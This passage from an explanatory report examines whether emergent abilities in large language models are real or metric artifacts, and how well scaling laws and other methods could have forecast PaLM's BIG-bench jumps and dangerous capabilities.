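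Du and colleagues ran a larger test, training three models of their own with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested the models repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. All three models started to improve on these four at about the same loss.

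Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same point, and the Brier score fell below the guessing level of 0.75 only after that point, so multiple choice grade did not create the threshold. But performance improved gradually past the threshold, so the curves bend but do not jump. Du and colleagues did not test PaLM or BIG-bench, and their threshold of 2.2 cannot be applied to PaLM's loss curve because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

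Berti and colleagues cite similar evidence from Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. How much the models learned from the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the biographies' share of the text, even when the researchers measured it by loss.

### A task that small models cannot do

Another reply is an attempt to prove that some abilities require a minimum size. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied questions that require following a chain, such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b; what is c?" A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text in a series of layers, each of which can combine information from different positions in the text. Under simplifying assumptions, Muşat proved that the number of linked facts a position can gather grows at most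 threefold per layer. A chain of D steps therefore needs at least log₃(2D) layers, so a chain of five steps needs at least three.

Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It does show that a change of metric cannot remove every threshold, because a network with too few layers lacks the information it needs. But the bound grows so slowly that it hardly constrains large models. The proof allows a network with ten layers to handle chains of more than 29,000 steps, though Muşat expects the real requirement to be higher. Even so, the proof gives no reason to think that PaLM's jumps between 62 and 540 billion parameters came from a shortage of layers.

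### PaLM and the wider claims

Schaeffer and colleagues never rescored the PaLM tasks that showed jumps, because Google had not opened the model to outside queries and its outputs were not available. Their analysis used only published PaLM results, chiefly Wei's annotations. Applying their conclusion about metrics to the 25% figure therefore means extrapolating from GPT-3's results on arithmetic and LaMDA's on a few tasks.

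The paper lists this among its limitations and concludes only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". It adds that large language models may still have emergent abilities, and that real abrupt changes and metric effects could both exist.

The university's publicity made stronger claims. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the preprint, quotes Schaeffer as saying that once researchers change the metrics, "the mirage disappears". It concludes that people need not worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. Schaeffer says that if it emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support a conclusion this broad, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose their metrics after the abilities had appeared.

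Stanford HAI also reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, but in the conference version of the paper, at most 5 of 39 metrics showed it.

Texts from 2026 treat this as a dispute with evidence on both sides. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says that the suddenness of emergence "has been contested" and reproduces a figure from Schaeffer and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because sharp transitions also appear under continuous metrics.

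Other researchers no longer treat score curves as the deciding evidence. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Berti and colleagues consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They find the case for emergence most convincing when researchers can identify a compact process inside the network that produces the ability, and they consider most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list untested by that standard.

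## Whether the jumps could have been predicted

How steeply scores rise doesn't determine how predictable the rise is. The jump J is the error of one simple forecast, a straight line through the scores of the two smaller models, so a better forecast may anticipate the same rise. In the earlier example of five-token answers, a straight line through the whole-answer scores projects 31% at 540B, far below the actual 59%. A straight line through the single-token scores projects 91% accuracy per token, which implies that about 63% of whole answers would be correct, only 4 points too high.

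Scores can also miss the straight-line prediction without jumping. If three models score 40%, 50% and 50%, a line through the first two scores overshoots the third by more than 10 points.

A BIG-bench task can improve sharply and still be predictable. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, researchers trained a small neural network to predict BIG-bench scores from the model family, its size, the task and the number of worked examples. One of the most predictable tasks was modified arithmetic, which rates high on breakthroughness and is on Wei's list of emergent abilities. The researchers suspect that the network's training data already included the same leap in other models, or in the same model with a different number of examples.

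### Why falling loss does not reveal when a score will rise

Developers can forecast a model's average loss on ordinary text fairly well. To forecast a task score, they also need a curve that connects the two. A common choice is the logistic scaling law, which Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, write as:

**score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))**

Here L is the average loss, b is the score at the bottom of the curve, a is the height of the rise, k sets the steepness, and L₀ is the loss at which the rise is half complete. If every model so far scores at chance, the data are enough to estimate only b. They give almost no information about L₀, even if L can be forecast accurately. Du and colleagues, for instance, found their threshold of 2.2 by training models past it.

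The earlier example of a smooth S-shaped curve had its halfway point at 540 billion parameters and gave scores of 25.3%, 29.2% and 62.5% for models of PaLM's three sizes. With the halfway point at 5.4 trillion, the scores would be 25.0%, 25.2% and 28.6%. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone shifts a score by about 4 points. The two smaller models' scores therefore could not be used to tell these tasks apart reliably, although the 540B scores differ by 34 points.

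Multiple-choice scores are also difficult to forecast because the forecast must cover the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 60%.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Biderman and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and checked how closely different measures of performance on each question tracked training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the correct option's share of the probability given to the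 listed options, about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The relationship was weaker still when they measured accuracy.

The Brier score had smoothed LaMDA's curves but did not restore the correlation between compute and scores, so a smoother curve is not necessarily more predictable. However, Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations on single questions and did not test forecasts of whole-task scores.

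### From GPT-3 to PaLM

Lukas Finnveden had been extrapolating language models' test scores for more than a year when Google announced PaLM. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), he compared PaLM's scores with S-shaped curves based only on GPT-3's results. The vertical axis ran from random guessing to an estimated maximum score, and the horizontal axis was loss. Finnveden had to infer PaLM's loss from its size and training data.

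PaLM's average followed the trend, as Google's 58-task average had. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes Word in Context. It matched the curves for common sense and reading, and fell below them for question answering, Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) and cloze and completion (filling in or finishing a text). Finnveden thought the gains on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, were impressive but unsurprising for an S-shaped curve.

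This was a fairer test than fitting a curve afterwards, but it provides little evidence about the 25% claim because none of the benchmarks came from BIG-bench. Finnveden also called the weighting of the benchmarks "totally arbitrary" and considered harder suites such as BIG-bench more informative than benchmarks that models had nearly solved. Training methods had also improved since GPT-3, so a result that matched the trend could mean that scale itself had helped less than expected.

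In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 showed roughly the same pattern as PaLM. Published GPT-4 results covered only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat expectations on one, fell short on two and met them on the fourth, so the average was again on trend.

### Forecasting PaLM's BIG-bench scores

The most direct test used the neural network that predicted modified arithmetic so well. The researchers withheld different parts of a set of 56,143 BIG-bench results from six model families to test its predictions. In the table, R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. Typical error is the root mean square error on a 100-point scale.

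| Withheld results | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | above 0.95 | under 5 points |
| All prompts with three examples | 0.93 | 6 points |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13 points |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27 points |

When a random selection of results was withheld, the network mostly interpolated between results in its training data, and it predicted emergent tasks almost as well as others (0.94 against 0.95). For the largest PaLM, it had to extrapolate from the 62B model and other model families, and it largely failed. Small test sets cannot explain an error of 27 points, because the researchers had excluded tasks with fewer than 100 questions.

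That supports the view that PaLM 540B's scores were hard to predict, but it does not show whether the jumps in particular were, because the R² of 0.15 covers all the tasks together, including any on which PaLM did worse than predicted. R² also depended on the method, rising to 0.57 when the researchers used a tenth of the withheld PaLM results to choose the network's settings, without training on them. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* describes these extrapolation results as preliminary.

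A curve designed for bends might do better. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, it is:

**y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)**

In this formula, y is the performance measure, x is scale, d is the location of the bend, f sets how sharp the bend is, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes. The formula extrapolated better than four older ones in seven of ten cases, which came from five BIG-bench tasks, each tested with one and two worked examples in the prompt. But these forecasts covered a single model size, 262 million parameters, as training data grew. The formula also has six unknown constants, too many to determine from PaLM's three model sizes.

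Caballero and colleagues also tested the limits of their method by training small networks to add four-digit numbers, averaging over a thousand training runs for each amount of data. Performance bent sharply at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only with results from at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed results from 415 upwards, almost exactly where the bend was. If a BIG-bench task has a similarly sharp bend between 62B and 540B, it could not be predicted from the smaller PaLM models' results.

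### How many tasks follow a trend

Average performance is easier to forecast than results on individual problems. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also found that results on individual problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

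*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, including some from BIG-bench. On 18 of them (39%), scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or rose along an S-shaped curve.

The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores fit one kind of trend, judged on results already collected. It doesn't measure how often forecasts would have been right, and other formulas might have predicted some of the S-shaped rises. The classification also depends on details of the experiment. On Commonsense QA, scores changed direction with scale in one study and followed a clean trend in another that used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options.

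Hu and colleagues tested forecasts on results their method had not seen. They trained a neural network on the histories of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. From the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic scaling laws had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss.

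An error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores barely moved. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data missed by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The forecasts also started from early scores of the same model whose later scores they predicted. Someone forecasting PaLM 540B from PaLM 62B would have had no early scores from the larger model.

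Small models can also mislead because they are poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to forecast the loss of one with 268 million. The forecast was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but they could find no reliable trend with only 4 or 16. Sensitivity to these settings declined with size, so the problem is probably milder for PaLM 8B, but a badly tuned small model would still distort any line drawn through its score.

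### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Two models with the same size, design and training data can still turn out differently. Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial parameters and usually the order of its training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports the results of repeating the same training with many seeds.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They varied either the number of layers, from 1 to 12, or the width, and trained 200 models with different random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A counting task with 250 seeds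 per size also produced two clusters.

The researchers then tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times, each time continuing training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better. In a third experiment, on forming English questions, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks got everything right and some got everything wrong.

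The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, for both addition and MMLU, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. This challenges the mirage argument in a different way than Du and colleagues' threshold does, because the sudden change here is between one training run and another.

Comparisons such as PaLM's use one training run per model size, so chance differences between runs can produce a large jump. Suppose that on a hypothetical task a successful run scores 75% and a failed one 25%, and the chance of success is 10% at 8B, 40% at 62B and 80% at 540B. Averaged over many runs, the scores would be 30%, 45% and 65%, which puts the 540B model only 4 points above the log-linear projection from the two smaller models. But with one run at each size, there is a 43% chance that the first two fail and the third succeeds. The scores would then be 25%, 25% and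 75%, which puts the 540B model 50 points above the projection.

Nobody knows how often this happened with PaLM. The addition networks were tiny and learned a single skill, and the Qwen experiment retrained parts of existing models on limited data, whereas PaLM learned from a vast mix of text. The larger model in the Qwen experiment was also more consistent. Still, adding more questions to a test would not remove this source of luck.

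### Warnings of dangerous capabilities

A developer who wants advance warning of a specific ability, such as assisting cyberattacks, needs a forecast of that ability, not just of average performance. The developer also needs a suitable test and some sign of the ability in existing models.

Researchers can look for signs of an ability before ordinary scores rise in several ways. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which measures success rates finely enough to detect abilities that an ordinary test would score as zero. Another method is to fine-tune small models on a task, so that the ability appears at a smaller scale, and extrapolate from there. The random-seed experiments suggest a third method, which is to train several small models and check whether any succeed, since some runs in those experiments succeeded at sizes where most failed.

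In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear during training by using changes inside the network that precede it. In all 15 test runs, the ability appeared within the predicted window of 300 training steps. But the method works on small models and on abilities whose precursors researchers already know, so it can't predict a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for.

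False alarms are also a risk. The BIG-bench predictor often overestimated scores on unfamiliar combinations of model and task, and sometimes predicted emergent abilities that did not appear. Developers who paused at every such warning would often pause unnecessarily, but if they waited for a clear rise in scores, they might already have trained a dangerous model.

Access to data affects who can warn of a jump. Caballero and colleagues point out that organisations with more computing power can collect more points on a curve and may therefore predict further ahead. Outside researchers and regulators would need developers to share results from intermediate model sizes and repeated runs, as well as the final scores.
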